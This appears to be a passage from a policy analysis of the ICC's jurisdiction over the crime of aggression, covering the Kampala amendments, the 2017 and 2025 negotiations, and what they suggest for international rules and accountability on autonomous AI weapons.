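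Under paragraph 4, the court may try the leaders of a member that commits aggression unless that member has already opted out by filing a declaration refusing the court's jurisdiction. A state can withdraw its declaration at any time and must consider doing so within three years, but it is free to keep it. *The Crime of Aggression* (Koh and Buchwald, 2015) reports that one Kampala draft would have required existing members to opt out by the end of 2015. The delegates dropped that deadline, so on a plain reading a government could opt out shortly before it attacked. A state that ratifies and opts out protects its own leaders, but the court can still try the leaders of another ratifying state that attacks it.

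Under paragraph 5, the ICC cannot try nationals of non-member states for aggression, or anyone for aggression committed on those states' territory. For war crimes, it is enough that the state where the crime took place is a member.

Paragraphs 6 to 8 let the Security Council consider a case first. Before opening an investigation, the prosecutor must check whether the Council has found that the state committed an act of aggression, and must notify the UN Secretary-General. If the Council has made that finding, the prosecutor may proceed. If six months pass without one, the prosecutor may proceed only if the court's Pre-Trial Division authorises it and the Council has not suspended the case.

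This window changes what a veto can do. Under the International Law Commission's 1994 draft for the court, which Koh and Buchwald quote, no complaint of aggression could go forward until the Council had found aggression, so one permanent member could have protected an ally by vetoing the finding. Under Article 15 bis, the Council has to pass a resolution to stop a case, and a permanent member that wants the case to continue can veto that resolution.

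Under paragraph 9, the Council's finding does not bind the judges, so they could acquit a leader whose state the Council had condemned. The French law professor Alain Pellet called this drafting "either unacceptable or incredibly bad" in *Response to Koh and Buchwald's Article*, because he thinks the Council should decide whether a state has committed aggression. The rule benefits defendants, because without it a political body could settle part of the charge against them.

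For cases that the Council refers, Article 15 ter has the same two delays but no opt-out and no exception for non-members. The Kampala delegates also adopted an understanding that the court may act on a referral whether or not the state concerned has accepted its jurisdiction. So the Council can expose almost any leader to a charge of aggression, but each of its five permanent members can veto a referral. France and the United Kingdom are ICC members but have not ratified the amendments, and the other three never joined the court.

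### The dispute over Article 121(5)

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the court could still prosecute nationals of France, Britain and other members that had not accepted the aggression amendment. The answer depended on Article 121(5) of the Rome Statute, which governs amendments to the articles that list and define the crimes. Under its first sentence, such an amendment comes into force only for the members that accept it. Under its second, the court "shall not exercise its jurisdiction" over the new crime when it is committed by nationals of a member that has not accepted the amendment, or on that member's territory.

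Two other articles also bear on the matter, which the second sentence seems to settle when read alone. Under Article 12(1), every state that joins the court accepts its jurisdiction over the listed crimes, and aggression had been on the list since 1998. Under Article 5(2), the members had to set the conditions for trying aggression, which they did at Kampala.

Liechtenstein argued for the wider reading in a paper that the International Criminal Court published in 2017. It said that from 2004 onwards, about half the delegations wanted the court to be able to prosecute only the leaders of states that had ratified, while the other half wanted the victim state's acceptance to be enough, as it is for the other crimes. The opt-out was the compromise, and Liechtenstein argued that an opt-out "only makes sense if the default position is 'in'". The Kampala draft had contained two rival understandings,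 one applying the second sentence of Article 121(5) and one setting it aside, and the delegates deleted both when they adopted the opt-out. They also allowed members to opt out before ratifying, which would be pointless if the court already could not prosecute the leaders of members that had not ratified.

Canada, Colombia, France, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom defended the narrower reading in a joint paper. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment does not bind a party that has not joined it. Under the Kampala resolution, the amendments enter into force "in accordance with article 121, paragraph 5". Supporters of the wider reading applied only the first sentence of that paragraph, which is about entry into force, but the six states saw no basis for ignoring the next. They objected that the wider reading would allow about thirty ratifications and an Assembly decision to extend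 the amendments to every member, a procedure "simply not stipulated in the Rome Statute". Other delegations added that no state could have accepted jurisdiction in 1998 over a crime that had no definition.

Koh and Buchwald, who represented the United States at Kampala, pointed to another weakness in the wider reading. Its supporters still required either the attacker or the victim to have ratified. If all members had accepted the court's jurisdiction over aggression when they joined, it is hard to see why any state would need to ratify.

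The narrower reading fits Article 121(5) better, while the wider one fits the opt-out better. Koh and Buchwald suggested that a state might opt out early to cover acts committed before it ratified, but that is a minor use for a clause delegates had fought over so hard. The question was still open in 2016, when the Oxford law professor Dapo Akande wrote in *Introduction to Symposium on Koh & Buchwald* that it "requires clarification".

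### The bargain of December 2017

The members tried to settle the question at the Assembly's session in New York in December 2017, when they had to decide whether to activate the court's jurisdiction. *The Activation of the Crime of Aggression in Perspective*, an EJIL Blog post by a member of the Swiss delegation, describes the negotiations. On 13 December delegates could activate the jurisdiction and say nothing about the dispute, confirm the narrower reading, or exempt every member that had not ratified and had put its objection on record. Under the last option, Canada, Colombia, France, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom would have been exempt without doing anything more, because the Assembly had already published their paper.

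By the Swiss author's count, 37 of the 46 states that spoke preferred the first option, rejected the second or were ready to explore the third. Only two openly rejected the third. The author does not name them, but France and the United Kingdom had jointly proposed the second option's wording in October and had said they would join a consensus only if the decision included that wording.

The two prevailed because of the voting rule and the timing. Activation needed 82 votes, barely 100 delegations were in the room, and the Assembly had never voted on a resolution. Most delegates believed a postponement would be permanent. The holdouts were willing to accept having no working crime of aggression, so the risk of delay put pressure only on the majority.

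At about eleven on the night of 14 December, the Assembly's vice-presidents presented a final text that delegates could accept or reject but not amend. Paragraph 2 confirmed the narrower reading, and paragraph 3 reaffirmed the independence of the court's judges. Bones and Ernst (2018) describe what followed in *ASP Plenary Meetings*, based on their own observation. The British delegate objected to paragraph 3, and France offered to join the consensus if that paragraph moved to the preamble. Palestine's delegate answered that he saw no need for the change and doubted that it was suggested in good faith. The Samoan delegate, who admitted that he was not a lawyer and did not understand what difference the move would make, drew applause from the whole room when he argued that a vote would make the court look weak. At about 12:40 a.m. the Assembly adopted the text unchanged, by consensus. According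 to Bones and Ernst, no state that spoke was "genuinely happy with the text".

The resolution activated the court's jurisdiction from 17 July 2018. Unless the Security Council refers the case, the court is not to try aggression committed by a national of a member that has not ratified the aggression amendments, or on that member's territory. Under the interpretation this replaced, the court could have tried such a member's leaders for attacking a ratifying state unless their government had opted out. A government that objects to the court's jurisdiction over aggression no longer has to opt out. Bones and Ernst attribute the British and French pressure to the loss of face that a public opt-out would involve.

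The legal force of paragraph 2 is still in doubt. The Swiss author notes that the Assembly did not use the procedure for amending the statute and named no other legal basis, and that most members plainly did not hold the view they were confirming. On this account the judges are free to decide for themselves, and an opt-out remains the only safe protection. As recently as August 2026, crimeofaggression.info's *Why ICC States Parties Should Ratify the Crime of Aggression Amendments* (2026) described the point as contested and the wider reading as the majority view among the states and experts that had taken a position. In practice, though, the narrower reading has won, because a prosecutor who relied on the wider one would have to start the court's first aggression case by contradicting a resolution that its members adopted by consensus.

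### Whom the court can try

The table applies these rules to aggression committed since 17 July 2018. "Ratifying" means that a member has accepted the Kampala amendments.

| Situation | Can the ICC try the attacker's leaders? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A ratifying member attacks a ratifying member | Yes | Both have accepted the amendments. The prosecutor may have to wait six months for the Security Council and then needs the judges' authorisation |
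| A ratifying member that has opted out attacks a ratifying member | No | The opt-out covers a state's own acts of aggression |
| A member that has not ratified attacks a ratifying member | No, under the 2017 resolution | On the wider reading, yes, unless the attacker had opted out |
| A ratifying member attacks a member that has not ratified | No, under the 2017 resolution | On the wider reading, yes, because the attacker's ratification would be enough |
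| A non-member attacks a ratifying member | No | Article 15 bis(5) excludes the nationals of non-members |
| A ratifying member attacks a non-member | No | Article 15 bis(5) excludes aggression on a non-member's territory |
| The Security Council refers the case | Yes, whoever attacked | Under Article 15 ter, membership, ratification and opt-outs do not matter, but any permanent member can veto the referral |

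Without a referral, the court can act only in the first row, and few wars are likely to fit that row. Ukraine and Guyana have both ratified the amendments, but Russia never joined the court, and Venezuela, which claims much of Guyana's territory, has not ratified them and is leaving the court.

### Few ratifications and fewer opt-outs

When ICC members reviewed the amendments in July 2025, 49 of the 125 had ratified them, and the court had opened no investigation into aggression, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025). The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank's *Amendments on the crime of aggression to the Rome Statute*, still listed 49 ratifications in August 2026. Seychelles ratified most recently, on 1 July 2025. Denmark's acceptance does not extend to Greenland or the Faroe Islands. Niger, one of the 49,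 is among the countries leaving the ICC.

Only two members are known to have opted out, and neither had ratified the amendments. Kenya opted out first, on 30 November 2015, as crimeofaggression.info's *Kenya lodged declaration of non-acceptance of ICC jurisdiction* (2016) reported. In 2017 a member that had opted out before ratifying, which can only have been Kenya, told the others that the unclear amendments had made opting out a difficult decision at home. Guatemala followed in 2018. The Delegation of Guatemala (2025) explained that the government wanted to accept the amendments on its own terms once it had completed its domestic procedures, but seven years after opting out it had not done so.

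Since 2017 a member that wants to stay out has not had to declare it, so the small number of opt-outs does not show that governments are unconcerned about the court.

Fear of being judged doesn't fully explain the small number of ratifications, since many small states that are unlikely to start a war have not ratified either. *Lessons learnt from the Kampala amendments, ratification procedures and their implementation* (2025), by Al-Haq and other NGOs, attributes this to the limits themselves. A state that ratifies gains protection only against other states that have ratified, so a government with a crowded legislative agenda has little reason to hurry. On this account, the powerful states' refusal to be judged led to other states' indifference.

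By September 2025, 15 of the 49 governments had written the definition into their own law, according to crimeofaggression.info's *Status of Ratification and Implementation of the Kampala Amendments* (2025). But the people most likely to have ordered an invasion are a country's head of state, head of government and foreign minister, and the NGOs note that another country's courts cannot try them while they are in office because international law gives them personal immunity.

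### The attempt to remove the limits in 2025

The Kampala delegates had promised to review the amendments seven years after the court's jurisdiction over aggression began. In April 2025 Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu formally proposed keeping the definition of aggression but replacing paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 15 bis to remove both the opt-out and the exclusion of non-members. The court could then act if either the state where the crime took place or the accused person's state of nationality had accepted the amendments. Any other state could accept the court's jurisdiction by a declaration.

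States disagreed almost as much about how the change should come into force as about the change itself. Under Article 121(4), most amendments bind all members once seven-eighths of them have ratified, which the working group put at 109 states. Fewer than half that number had ratified the Kampala amendments in fifteen years. Some delegates also objected that a state could be bound by the new rules on jurisdiction without having accepted the definition of the crime. A member that disagreed could leave the ICC with immediate effect under Article 121(6).

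To get around the threshold, Liechtenstein drafted a resolution that would have brought the new rules into force for each state one year after that state ratified them. But under those rules the victim state's acceptance would be enough, so a president whose own government had refused the amendment could still face trial for attacking a state that had accepted it. Harmonisation was meant to allow such trials, so the resolution did not address the problem that objectors had raised in 2017.

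Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom submitted a counter-draft. In its first version, the members would consider harmonisation only after two-thirds of them had ratified the Kampala amendments. That required 84 ratifications, 35 more than there were. Fifteen members had ratified since late 2017, so at the same pace the condition would not have been met until the early 2040s. According to the Coalition for the ICC, the final version allowed a new session after seven years if two-thirds had not ratified by then.

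Bardelle's *A Historic Chance Missed* describes the special session from the viewpoint of a human rights organisation that had campaigned for the change. Germany spoke in favour on behalf of 34 states, and others, including Nigeria, Mexico and Ukraine, also supported the change. Brazil, Australia, Mali and Uganda joined the five sponsors of the counter-draft in expressing doubts or opposition. The United States and China attended as observers and opposed the change, with China arguing that only the Security Council can determine an act of aggression. The American delegation also threatened the court with diplomatic, political and legal action if it did not drop its cases against the United States and Israel.

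Supporters could have called a vote, but adoption needed two-thirds of all members and more than twenty were absent. An addendum to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2025) records that several delegations had also called consensus the only acceptable basis for a decision. On 9 July the members agreed to take stock at a meeting in 2027 and to consider the proposal at another special session in 2029. They committed themselves to "strengthening the jurisdiction of the Court over the crime of aggression" but could not agree that there was a gap in it. The resolution records that "many States Parties" saw a gap and that others thought the rules reflect "a balance agreed at Kampala and confirmed in 2017".

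Bardelle found it ironic that France, the United Kingdom and Canada opposed harmonisation while supporting a special tribunal for aggression against Ukraine. The two positions are consistent if their concern is who might be judged, because the special tribunal deals with one war, in which their own leaders are not suspects.

### The case for the limits

States that hold the narrower view give reasons other than avoiding judgment. Canada, France, the United Kingdom and three other states wrote in 2017 that members that had not ratified "deserve to know whether the aggression amendments will apply to them", and that it was unfair to leave the court "the burden to decide" so controversial a question. Delegates on the same side pointed out that prosecutors might charge heads of state under a law their parliaments had never approved. Guatemala, which the working group had listed among the friends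 of the proposal, made a more modest argument in 2025. It said it had not yet managed to adopt the original amendments and could hardly begin a new procedure for "an amendment to the amendment".

Koh and Buchwald gave the fullest American defence. A judge cannot convict a leader of aggression without first finding that the state committed an act of aggression, so a criminal trial also judges a government. They pointed out that the ICJ can judge a state only with that state's separate consent, and found it "inconceivable" that the governments at Rome had agreed to less protection than that.

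Nuremberg looks like an exception, but Koh and Buchwald quoted Akande's argument, in a 2010 paper, that the Allies could consent on Germany's behalf because they had taken over its government. Japan still had its own government, which agreed to the Tokyo trial. The argument is legally tidy, but consent given by a defeated country's occupiers is hardly the free choice that the American lawyers wanted to protect. Pellet thought that the objection about judging states would also apply to some genocide trials, which the ICC can hold without the accused state's consent. The one significant difference he saw was that the UN Charter gives the Security Council the task of determining aggression but has no similar provision for genocide.

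Another American argument was that the court's power over aggression could make governments less willing to use force to stop atrocities. Sarah Sewall, a senior State Department official, gave this warning in a 2015 speech summarised in Bellinger (2016), *USG Concerns with the ICC Aggression Amendments*. She also expected investigations to hinder peace negotiations and distract a young court from its main work. Koh and Buchwald added that they had heard "anecdotal evidence" of hesitation over Syria. This is weak support, because the court had no power to try aggression at the time, and the Kampala terms would have exempted Americans anyway. Pellet replied that discouraging powerful states from using force was an important goal.

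John Bellinger, the State Department's chief lawyer under George W. Bush, warned in 2008 that applying the new rules to non-members would "almost certainly provoke a serious new crisis" with Washington. He later called the exclusion of non-members a "critical diplomatic success".

Pellet harshly attacked the American position. He noted that Koh and Buchwald criticised the wording of Article 8 bis but preferred that of Resolution 3314, which has similar ambiguities. In his view, the main difference is that the 1974 resolution is optional guidance for the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, whereas independent judges will interpret Article 8 bis. He also argued, less convincingly, that insisting no foreign court may try American leaders for aggression amounts to admitting that they are likely to face such accusations, but an innocent person may also distrust a particular court.

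The wording still matters on this account, because a vague term such as "manifest" worries a government more when it cannot control who interprets it. Better drafting might have reduced the resistance but probably would not have ended it, since the six states did not complain about the definition in their 2017 paper.

### Limits to expect for AI weapons

The governments that negotiated over aggression were not thinking about autonomous weapons, so applying their behaviour to the Geneva talks is an inference. The comparison is also weaker because a charge of aggression targets national leaders for their decision to go to war. France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and New Zealand resisted such charges but had already accepted the ICC's jurisdiction over war crimes, so they might object less to a court that examined how their forces used a weapon. The United States, Russia, China, India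 and Israel have not accepted even the ICC's jurisdiction over war crimes.

If the pessimistic reading is right, governments will want any state that stays silent to be treated as having refused oversight. A future agreement on autonomous weapons might include a complaints procedure or a committee that investigates strikes, but states would probably have to accept that power separately. If negotiators compromised on an opt-out, the history of the negotiations over aggression suggests that reluctant governments would later try to turn it into an opt-in.

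States will also seek protection for non-parties. If a non-party's autonomous drone killed civilians in a country that had joined, the victims' government would want its acceptance to be enough for a court to hear the case. The drone's owner would want its own acceptance to be required too. Non-members won this protection at Kampala, although they had no vote.

A political body may also review a complaint first, and it then matters what happens if that body does nothing. Under Article 15 bis, the prosecutor can go on to the judges if the Security Council does nothing for six months. If a committee that worked by consensus, as the CCW does, had to approve each complaint, a single member could block one indefinitely.

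The CCW's parties in Geneva have put off deciding whether the instrument their experts are to write will be binding. After agreeing on a text, the Kampala delegates also left a decisive step for later, and in 2017 France and the United Kingdom used that step to narrow what had been agreed. The Assembly could in theory have outvoted them, but objectors in Geneva will be stronger because the CCW's parties cannot outvote Russia or the United States.

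ICC members could bypass the CCW by adding a new war crime to the Rome Statute, such as using a weapon without any human control over its targets. Article 121(5) would apply to that amendment without the dispute that arose over aggression, which was already on the Statute's list of crimes. The court could not try the new crime if it was committed by nationals of a member that had rejected the amendment, or on that member's territory. That exemption covers only members, so soldiers from a non-member might still face trial for using such a weapon in a country that had accepted the amendment. The United States opposed that result for aggression and would very likely demand an exemption again.

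## The case that existing law already covers AI weapons

Deliberately attacking civilians is already a war crime under the Rome Statute, whether the attacker uses a rifle, a missile or a drone that picks its own targets. A prosecutor investigating an AI weapon that has killed civilians therefore has a defined crime to work with, whereas the ICC's prosecutors had no definition of aggression to put in a charge before 2010. If existing law is enough, aggression is the wrong precedent, because states had to create that crime and would not need to create a new one for AI weapons. Russia and the United States are the best-known supporters of the view that existing law is enough, but they do not mention aggression when they argue for it, so the contrast is an inference.

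### The Russian and American positions

The CCW's parties met in September 2026 to prepare for the November conference, the week after their experts had adopted the set of elements. According to an automatic transcript, published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate called international humanitarian law "fully applicable" to weapons that use AI and saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions or prohibitions. He expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm done in war. He also described human control as important for obeying the law, but wanted its forms and methods "left up to states to decide" rather than set by a common standard.

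The American position rests on a Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in 2023, which requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the law-of-war institute at West Point, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani pick out three arguments that American delegates make at every session:

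- Existing law already demands human judgment where it matters, in identifying targets and weighing the harm to civilians.
- A fixed standard of control would handicap forces fighting enemies who ignore it.
- People remain accountable throughout, because commanders set a weapon's mission, operators watch over it and lawyers review it before anyone uses it.

In March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. By September it was praising the paragraphs on "control and human judgment" that the experts had agreed on, and it said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons. On this view, existing law is sufficient but needs more explanation, which a group of experts can provide without creating new obligations.

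American diplomats have long paired this argument with a claim about the technology. The United States' 2020 statement to the same group, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, listed using these technologies to *achieve* humanitarian benefits as one of the main challenges.

### Rules that apply to any weapon

The rules come from customary law and from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states. The United States, India and Israel never joined the protocol, but they accept the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The Harpy, the radar-hunting drone, shows how those duties apply when no person picks the particular target.

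Under the duty of distinction, a commander could send a radar-seeking weapon over a front line where only military radars transmit, but not over an airport whose civilian radar the weapon might mistake for a military one.

Proportionality is harder. A gunner can weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain for one target at a time, but the commander who launches the drone has to weigh them in advance for every radar it might attack.

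The duty of precaution includes calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. A commander who will lose contact with the weapon after launch cannot do this, so he needs to set tighter limits on where and for how long it searches.

These duties support the Russian and American argument quite well. They produce limits on area and duration, which many supporters of a new treaty want, even though their drafters did not have autonomous weapons in mind.

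Article 36 of the protocol requires a government that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Pentagon's rules require similar reviews. But each government reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Software makes these reviews harder, because an update can change how a weapon recognises targets after the lawyers have approved it. France and the United States told the September meeting that the experts had not settled how to review modified weapons.

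Article 8 of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to breach some of these duties. It covers anyone who intentionally directs an attack against civilians, and anyone in a war between states who launches an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) notes that an attacker commits the first of these offences on launching the attack, even if it harms nobody. It also cites ICC judgments accepting that an indiscriminate attack may count as an attack on civilians, and that the use of an indiscriminate weapon can help to prove it. By that reasoning, an officer who knowingly sent an indiscriminate autonomous weapon into a crowded town could face a charge today.

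Article 8 does not make failing to take precautions a crime in itself, and its list of crimes in civil wars omits the offence of causing excessive harm. Its clause on inherently indiscriminate weapons applies only to weapons that states have banned comprehensively and listed in an annex, which they have never written. A commander who trusted bad software in good faith might break the law on precautions without committing a crime the ICC can try.

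### One campaign and two crimes

From October 2022 Russian forces fired missiles at Ukraine's power stations and substations. In 2024 ICC judges issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, and then for Sergei Shoigu, defence minister at the time of the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the four men were responsible for directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive harm to civilians. The strikes were also part of an invasion, and bombardment is one of the listed acts of aggression, so Shoigu could in principle have been charged with aggression as well as war crimes, but the court has jurisdiction only over the war crimes.

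The difference comes from Article 12 of the Rome Statute, which allows the court to hear a war crimes case if either the state where the crime took place or the suspect's own state consents. A state that has not joined can consent by a declaration, as Ukraine did before it became a member. The prosecutors' draft policy gives the example of a missile launched from one state at civilians in another. They argue that the crime takes place in both states, so the consent of either is enough, and that the same holds for a cyber attack on a hospital across a border. Their reasoning applies equally to an attack by an autonomous drone across a border.

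| | War crimes | Aggression |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose consent does the court need?** | Ukraine's is enough | Russia would also have to join the court and ratify the Kampala amendments, unless the Security Council referred the case |
| **Who could face the charge?** | Anyone responsible, from the minister to the officer who fired | Only those who control or direct the state's actions |
| **What must prosecutors prove?** | That the suspect meant to hit civilian objects, or knew that the harm would be clearly excessive | That the suspect planned, prepared, started or carried out a manifest violation of the UN Charter |
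| **Would it matter if Russia had been acting in lawful self-defence?** | No | Yes, because there would be no aggression |

If Russia had used autonomous drones instead of missiles, every entry in the table would stay the same. The limits that governments negotiated at Kampala and in New York apply only to aggression, so they would not apply to a war crimes case over an AI weapon. A prosecutor might still struggle to prove what the suspect intended when software had chosen the target.

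### The seven-year opt-out

Governments did win one protection from war crimes charges. Article 124 of the Rome Statute lets a state joining the court refuse its jurisdiction for seven years over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. France pressed for the clause in the negotiations, and both France and Colombia used it. France withdrew its declaration in 2008, a year early, and Colombia's expired in 2009.

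The Kampala delegates reviewed the clause in 2010 and kept it. In 2015 the Assembly adopted an amendment deleting it, but the deletion takes effect only after seven-eighths of the members ratify it, and only a minority have. The clause therefore remains in force, and Ukraine used it when it ratified the Statute in 2024. Ukraine declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals, which would protect them until the end of 2031. Lawyers disagree about the declaration's effect because Ukraine had already accepted the court's jurisdiction without this exception. The declaration does not protect Russian soldiers, but it might protect Ukrainian drone operators, who are fighting in the war where armies are testing autonomous functions most intensively.

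Article 124 is much weaker than the opt-out for aggression. A state can invoke it only on joining, and the protection expires, whereas a member can stay outside the aggression amendments permanently. Three states are known to have used Article 124, and more than a hundred joined without it. Governments seem more willing to accept a court that judges how their soldiers fight than one that judges their decision to go to war.

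### The ICC prosecutor's policy on cyber crimes

Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court recently had to decide whether existing crimes cover a new technology. In June 2023 they announced a policy on crimes committed by computer, and they published a draft in March 2025 and the final version that December. The policy does not create crimes or widen the court's jurisdiction, according to *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The prosecutors treat the Rome Statute as technology-neutral, meaning they ask whether someone committed each element of a crime, whatever tool that person used.

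The March draft of the policy defined "cyber" to include artificial intelligence. It noted that software can be the means of a crime even when it works exactly as its owner planned, as with a program that automatically picks targets and approves strikes on them. On this account, a prosecutor investigating a system like the Gospel would not need evidence that it had malfunctioned or been hacked. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the final policy also raises AI's potential to facilitate international crimes and the need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility. It does not yet resolve these issues.

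According to a commentary published by the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, armed forces are already using AI to support targeting decisions in situations that prosecutors are investigating, and this raises serious doubts about whether those forces are obeying the law.

*Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026), written for the British research institute Chatham House, also concludes that the core international crimes need no new law when people commit them by cyber means. Only human beings can commit crimes under the Rome Statute, so an AI application cannot be a defendant, but developers, programmers, operators and commanders can all use one to commit them.

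The prosecutors' policy is a much more encouraging precedent than aggression for those who think existing law is enough. The prosecutors took about two and a half years, consulted widely and needed no vote by governments. But the policy binds nobody outside the prosecutor's office, and the judges have not ruled on it. CADE knew of no public case focused on cyber crimes.

### Could a special rule weaken the general ones?

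Some opponents of a treaty also think a new rule could do harm. Lawyers have long recognised the risk of argument *a contrario*, which treats a specific ban as permission for whatever it leaves out. If states banned attacks by autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control", an officer who had kept control as the treaty defined it might claim that his attack was lawful. The general rules would still forbid the attack if he expected excessive harm to civilians.

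According to Mako and Al-Thani, American officials are also concerned that too much emphasis on technical control over machines can obscure the basic requirement that commanders and operators answer for lethal decisions. An army could design its procedures to pass the control test, for example by having somebody press a button, and give less thought to whether the attack should happen at all.

Drafters can also weaken a duty by restating it in softer words. Under the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft the experts were working on that December, states "should" conduct legal reviews of autonomous weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol requires its parties to conduct such reviews. The drafters included the words "in addition to their legal obligations", without which the text could have turned a duty into a recommendation.

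Governments on both sides of the treaty debate share some of this unease. India warned the September meeting against a "parallel set of rules". Panama, which wants a binding protocol, insisted that nobody could interpret the experts' text in a way that conflicted with existing obligations.

A new weapons treaty could weaken the general rules that already apply, but this danger is probably manageable. The Kampala delegates faced it with aggression and adopted an understanding that their definition did not limit other rules of international law. A weapons treaty could include a similar clause. The CCW's parties banned blinding lasers in 1995 without any obvious loss to the general rules on attacks, which is some evidence that specific and general rules can work together.

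### The reply from the ICRC and Austria

Nobody in Geneva disputes that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but there is disagreement about whether it is sufficient. In a Reuters interview carried by ThePrint in March 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, said that some states wanted new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability.

Austria's delegate objected at the September meeting that states needed legal clarity and should avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which could undermine the law itself. Austria does pay attention to existing law. Wilmshurst and colleagues found that, of the more than one hundred states that had published or joined a position on the law of cyberspace, only Austria mentioned international criminal law.

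There is good evidence that states interpret the law differently. Russia would let each state choose its own form of control, the United States asks for "appropriate" judgment, and more than seventy states supported a binding standard of human control in March 2026. Israel's use of Lavender, a system that proposed people as targets in Gaza, shows how loosely "appropriate" might be interpreted. Mako and Al-Thani cite accounts that operators spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, with a reported error rate of 10 per cent. The Israeli military has disputed the reporting behind such accounts. If the accounts are right, a human approved every strike, but the general rules do not specify how long that review should have taken.

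The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, makes the most detailed case for specific rules. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC endorsed the experts' draft as a basis for negotiation, insisted on keeping the draft's practical detail about human control, and asked for two additions that go beyond existing law.

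One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that target people. Humanitarian law allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers, but not those who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A soldier can become protected in a second, by dropping a rifle or raising both hands, and the commander may have launched the weapon an hour before. The ICRC "finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. It also expects that police forces could acquire them, and that criminals or terrorists might too. Human rights law allows the police to use force only as a last resort.

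The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Existing law also allows attacks on civilian objects while an army is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon programmed to hit the bus might strike when it is carrying civilians again. A tank remains a military object, so the commander's judgment at launch is much more likely to hold when the weapon arrives.

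Both proposals deal with the interval between the last human decision and the strike. The general rules require the commander to allow for that interval but set no method for doing so. The ICRC wants to rule out the cases in which commanders are most likely to get this wrong, even though this would forbid some attacks that are lawful now.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) also complains that the first five prohibitions in the earlier draft largely repeated humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch concluded that the prohibitions needed strengthening, but Russia could agree with that description and conclude that they were unnecessary.

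### What the opponents of new rules answer

The American reply to Austria is that a single standard would be wrong for most weapons. Mako and Al-Thani compare a ship's defence against incoming drones, which may have to fire with little human input, with a drone that circles over a city looking for targets, where a human has more reason to intervene. A rule strict enough for the city could leave the ship defenceless, and one loose enough for the ship would do little to protect the city's residents. This is a serious objection to a fixed threshold, but a weaker one to the ICRC's second proposal, under which the crew could still shoot down the attacking drones because they are military by nature.

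The United States proposes that states address differing interpretations by voluntarily exchanging information about how they apply the law, in a group with a multi-year mandate and expert subgroups on legal and technical questions. India also wants a forum where states can compare their practice. Such exchanges could narrow some disagreements, especially about testing and legal reviews, where armed forces have technical reasons to learn from one another. But a government with an unusually permissive interpretation could decline to take part, or describe its practice without changing it.

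National policy is also easier to change than a treaty. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, as it did in 2023. According to Mako and Al-Thani, in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic the Pentagon resisted contract terms that would have restricted fully autonomous weapons and demanded access for "any lawful use". Under that formula, the only limits are those that American lawyers think existing law requires.

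Courts normally settle disagreements about what a general rule requires. In a case against a French or British commander, the ICC could do this if the national courts did not. Russia and the United States reject the ICC's authority over their nationals, even for crimes on a member's territory, and the United States has imposed sanctions on the court. Both countries rely on the existing rules in the Geneva talks, but they oppose the only permanent international court that could convict their commanders of breaking those rules.

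## The case for going ahead without the states that object

The ICC cannot try Russia's leaders for invading Ukraine, and Russia can veto any Security Council referral that would allow the court to do so. Ukraine and its allies responded by founding a separate court. On a fourth reading of the record, progress on aggression usually came when governments went ahead without the states that objected. Governments created the ICC itself in 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with the United States, China and Israel among those against. If the Rome conference had needed consensus, the Kampala delegates would have had no court to give the crime to. On this reading, governments that want binding rules on autonomous weapons should write them now, and let Russia and the United States join later or not at all. Campaigners for such a treaty usually take the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as their model,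 and adding aggression to that list is an inference.

### A court for one war

Neither Russia nor Ukraine belonged to the ICC when the full-scale invasion began in February 2022, as Siegle notes in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine*. Ukraine joined in January 2025, but this did not give the court jurisdiction over Russia's aggression, because Russia is still not a member.

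Ukraine's allies got around this by using a power Ukraine already had. Any state may try crimes committed on its own soil, and Ukraine's criminal code already punished aggressive war. In May 2025 Ukraine asked the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, to help it set up a tribunal. The Council had expelled Russia three weeks after the invasion. President Zelensky and the Council's secretary general, Alain Berset, signed the agreement on 25 June 2025. The tribunal's power rests on "the territorial jurisdiction of Ukraine", so it does not need Russia's consent. Two weeks later, the supporters of harmonisation failed to win the same rule at the ICC.

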